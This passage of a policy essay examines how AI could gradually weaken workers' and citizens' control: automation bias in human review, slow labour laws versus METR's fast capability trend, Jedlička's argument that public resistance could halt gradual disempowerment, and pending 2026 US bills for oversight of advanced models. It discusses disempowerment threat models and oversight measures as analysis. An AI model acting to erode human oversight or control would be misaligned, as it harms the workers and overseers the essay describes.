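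A duty based on results comes next, because it can apply to any technology and any number of workers. Bans work well for practices that are easy to define and that almost nobody defends, such as cameras in workplace toilets. Human review is the least reliable unless the law specifies what the reviewer must do, but legislators rely on it heavily.

### When review becomes a signature

Experiments suggest that people who check a machine's advice often stop looking for mistakes. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked students to watch the gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer aid that was highly reliable but not perfect. Students without the aid responded to 97 per cent of the events that mattered. Those with it responded to only 59 per cent of the events that the aid missed, although they had the same gauges.

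Training helps people resist a machine's wrong suggestions, but not enough. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 per cent to about 45 per cent when the suggestion was wrong. A personnel officer approving many dismissals will probably be no more careful than doctors looking for cancer.

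People don't always defer to software. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. But as software improves, reviewers will see fewer mistakes, so they will probably trust it more.

The scheduler who reviews a draft rota also has a reason to approve it, since rejecting it means writing another. If the software is usually right, approving nearly everything may be sensible. The company's decisions might then be good, but the scheduler would still have no influence over them.

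Better rules could make the review more than a formality. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested designs that made people think before accepting AI advice, for example by having them give their own answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, although people liked the most effective ones least. Regulators could also plant some wrong recommendations and count how many the reviewers catch, as airport security does with images of fake weapons in X-ray scans. A company whose reviewers caught almost none would find it hard to claim that people made its decisions.

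### How long the law takes

A good law can still come too late. The table shows how long some earlier checks took. For the car workers' contracts, it counts the years from Ford's first assembly line.

| Start | Check | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Watertown strike, August 1911 | Stopwatch ban, March 1915 | 3 years 7 months |
| Ford's first assembly line, April 1913 | First General Motors contract, February 1937 | 23 years 10 months |
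| Ford's first assembly line, April 1913 | First Ford contract, June 1941 | 28 years 2 months |
| Platform Work Directive proposal, December 2021 | Deadline for national laws, December 2026 | 5 years |

The General Motors figure for the wait is somewhat too high, because the company adopted Ford's methods only around 1923. The Platform Work Directive's figure is too low for most of Europe. According to Thoughts of European's *Zero for 27* (2026), a blog post, no government voted against the Directive in October 2024 and only Germany abstained. Yet the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, could name only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having adopted the necessary laws. About half of the other 24 countries were debating theirs. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*,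 puts the final number at four, and reports that unions fear some of the others will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law. A government that doesn't want to oppose a protection openly can delay it by not passing the laws it requires, though it risks a fine.

AI is changing much faster than this. METR, a group that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete half the time, based on how long skilled people take to do them. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mostly software tasks. At that rate, it would double twelve times in the time between the Watertown strike and the stopwatch ban, and almost seventeen times in the five years the Directive took. Nobody can be confident that the trend will continue for so long,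 but even a quarter of those doublings would matter to a legislator.

The estimate of the speed seems fairly solid as a measure of test performance. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, although the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of about two. The doubling time could still be biased if METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks.

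Test performance may be a weaker guide to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated tasks are 33 times as long as those AI handles at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google, and Naam finds that the gap is growing. This is a good reason not to use METR's figure to predict when employers will replace people. But the gap is only limited comfort to lawmakers, because even if the length of the tasks AI handles at work doubled only once a year, it would grow 32-fold in five years.

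Some laws keep oversight from falling behind new technology by making the employer wait. Under Germany's consent rule, an employer can't use new software until the works council agrees. If software changes faster, the council may need more staff and better experts to handle the extra requests, but in the meantime the delay falls on the employer. When regulators have to update a rule after each new product, the delay falls on workers instead.

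### Whether people would let it happen

People might also resist long before they lost the power to do so. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes this objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that scenarios of gradual disempowerment include plenty of feedback that makes AI's spread worse and almost none that slows it. People in these scenarios are onlookers, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI.

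Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Public beliefs about AI could matter as much as its actual effects. If the public blames AI for layoffs, it may demand limits even if bad management was the real cause. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of very advanced AI changes society enough to redirect or stop its development, which means that predicting disempowerment could help prevent it.

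Kulveit and colleagues consider this possibility only briefly. They reply that companies will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and that AI may help governments suppress revolts. Jedlička is right that this leaves out much of what happens when people fight back. But he concedes that current protests are too small to halt the spread of AI, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. He also accepts that people whose incomes depend on AI companies could become a powerful bloc defending them, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval.

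American politics in 2026 gives his argument some support. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, concluded that AI probably decided few races, but that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety rules did well. AI companies' spending has so far not won voters over.

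Politicians have responded. In June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. By December, three serious federal bills on advanced AI were pending, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

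- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast models improve and require "meaningful human oversight" of their development.

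All three would let a new regulator in the Commerce Department block dangerous models. They also look fairly enforceable, because releasing a model is a visible act by a known company, and the SAFE AI Act's evaluators would have a better chance of understanding the model than an outsider would. Their weak point is delay. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the SAFE AI Act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. At METR's rate, that length would double five times in 18 months, to 864 hours, or more than five months of full-time work.

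None of the bills is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the eleven had reached a vote of the full House. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) described Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as still pressing their leaders for a vote on their own bill. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and any bill would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The White House can act faster on its own. A body it calls the SI Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, but a later administration could presumably drop that demand just as quickly.

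So Jedlička has good reason to expect opposition, but opposition doesn't limit anyone until it becomes a rule that someone enforces. The Watertown moulders won such a rule in under four years because a friendly Congress already controlled the arsenals' funding. Today's voters have a larger majority behind them than the moulders probably ever had, but they have less time to turn it into an enforced rule.

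The three federal bills may also address only part of the problem. They regulate how companies build and release the most advanced models, which could prevent a disaster, but they would not stop an insurer from buying an approved model and letting it write the rota and then settle claims. The American laws that come closest to limiting such decisions are state workplace laws such as SB 947, which carries a penalty of $500 per violation.
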